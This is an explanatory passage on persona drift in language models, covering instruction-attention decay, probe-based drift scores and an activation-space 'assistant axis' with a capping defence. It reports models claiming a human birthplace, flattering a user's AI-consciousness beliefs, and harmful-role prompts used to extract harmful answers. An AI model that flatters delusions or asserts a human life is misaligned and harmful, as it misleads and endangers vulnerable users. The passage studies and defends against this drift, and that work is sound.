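In an attention head of a smaller LLaMA-2 model, the researchers found that the share of attention given to an instruction stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If a model spread its attention evenly, the share would decline smoothly, and a 100-token instruction would receive 20% of the attention after 500 tokens and 5% after 2,000.

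This shows that attention to the instruction falls as drift increases, but not that one causes the other. The researchers then increased the instruction's share of attention without retraining the model. This balanced following the instruction with performing well on other tasks better than repeating the instruction before each message did. The improvement fits their explanation, although extra attention to the instruction might help even if the drift had another cause. Shuster and colleagues addressed mistaken identity in a similar way, by having BlenderBot attend again to its character description.

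Luo and Laban adapted the probe method for SPASM, in which one model plays a client seeking help. Their three questions ask which values guide the client's decisions, how the client copes with stress, and what motivates the client at this stage of life. The client model answers them once before the conversation. During the conversation, a separate call to the same model, with the same persona and the history so far, answers them again. If $E$ turns an answer into a vector, $A^{(0)}$ is the first answer and $A^{(t)}$ is the answer at turn $t$, then

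$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

Two answers with the same meaning should score close to 0.

Human annotators no longer found role reversals after the history was relabelled as "self" and "partner", and the relabelling also reduced drift. It lowered the drift score by 0.024–0.042 across three models on the questions about values and stress. A drop of 0.04 is modest, equivalent to the similarity between answers rising from 0.86 to 0.90. On motivation, the score fell by 0.031 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.008 for Qwen-Plus, but did not change reliably for DeepSeek-V3.2. Unclear labels therefore seem to explain only part of the drift.

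The drift score doesn't measure whether a change was appropriate. For example, a client who has just received good advice might sensibly describe a new way of coping with stress. The score is also poorly suited to detecting factual errors, because "my two children motivate me" and "my three children motivate me" would have very similar vectors.

Drift remains a problem in newer systems. Even after OSPD training, consistency scores fell between 10 and 60 turns. But the drift follows a pattern. Ko and Geiping also had copies of the same model debate each other. The conversations began alike, then moved towards a style typical of that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. They cite a case Anthropic reported in 2025, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols.

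### The Assistant Axis

Probe questions measure drift through a model's answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, an Anthropic Fellows study, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions. Another language model then removed the answers that were not in character.

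The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers for each role, and did the same for answers the models gave as ordinary assistants. If $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$ and there are $R$ roles, the axis is

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

A reply's position along $v$ shows how closely the model's activity resembles its usual activity as an assistant. The researchers used a standard statistical method to find the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction was similar to $v$, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other.

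Pushing a model away from the assistant end could also make it invent a human life, so a change of character can lead directly to claims that are impossible for a machine. Playing an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally named the laboratory that developed it when asked about its origins. After the push, it said it was born in São Paulo.

Three other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that revealed emotional distress or pressed a model to describe its own experience caused this shift, while practical questions kept the model in its usual role.

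A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53–77% of the variation in that position. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Some of what looks like gradual drift may therefore be a response to increasingly emotional or probing messages. In one conversation, a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought Qwen back from the role of an insider trader.

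Some of the conversations that moved away from the assistant end became harmful. In one, a simulated user was developing a theory of AI consciousness and mentioned worried relatives, but Qwen still replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Across many roles, replies further from the assistant end were more often followed by harmful answers. The correlation was only moderate because a harmless role, such as an angel, can be as far from an assistant as a harmful one, such as a demon.

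To limit this movement, the researchers set a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the rule for an activation $h$ is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the rule moves it up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The researchers set the minimum near the average position of ordinary assistant replies and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers.

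The limit reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful character to get a harmful answer. Scores did not fall overall on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with the limit in place, Qwen answered more cautiously and no longer encouraged the user's beliefs.

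The researchers chose the best settings using the same tests that measured the benefit, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. The users in the long conversations were simulated, and none of the models was among the most capable at the time.

The method also stabilises only one character, the default assistant. With the limit in place, Qwen still played the insider trader but refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This is safer, but a novelist who wants a convincing villain might find the character less consistent.
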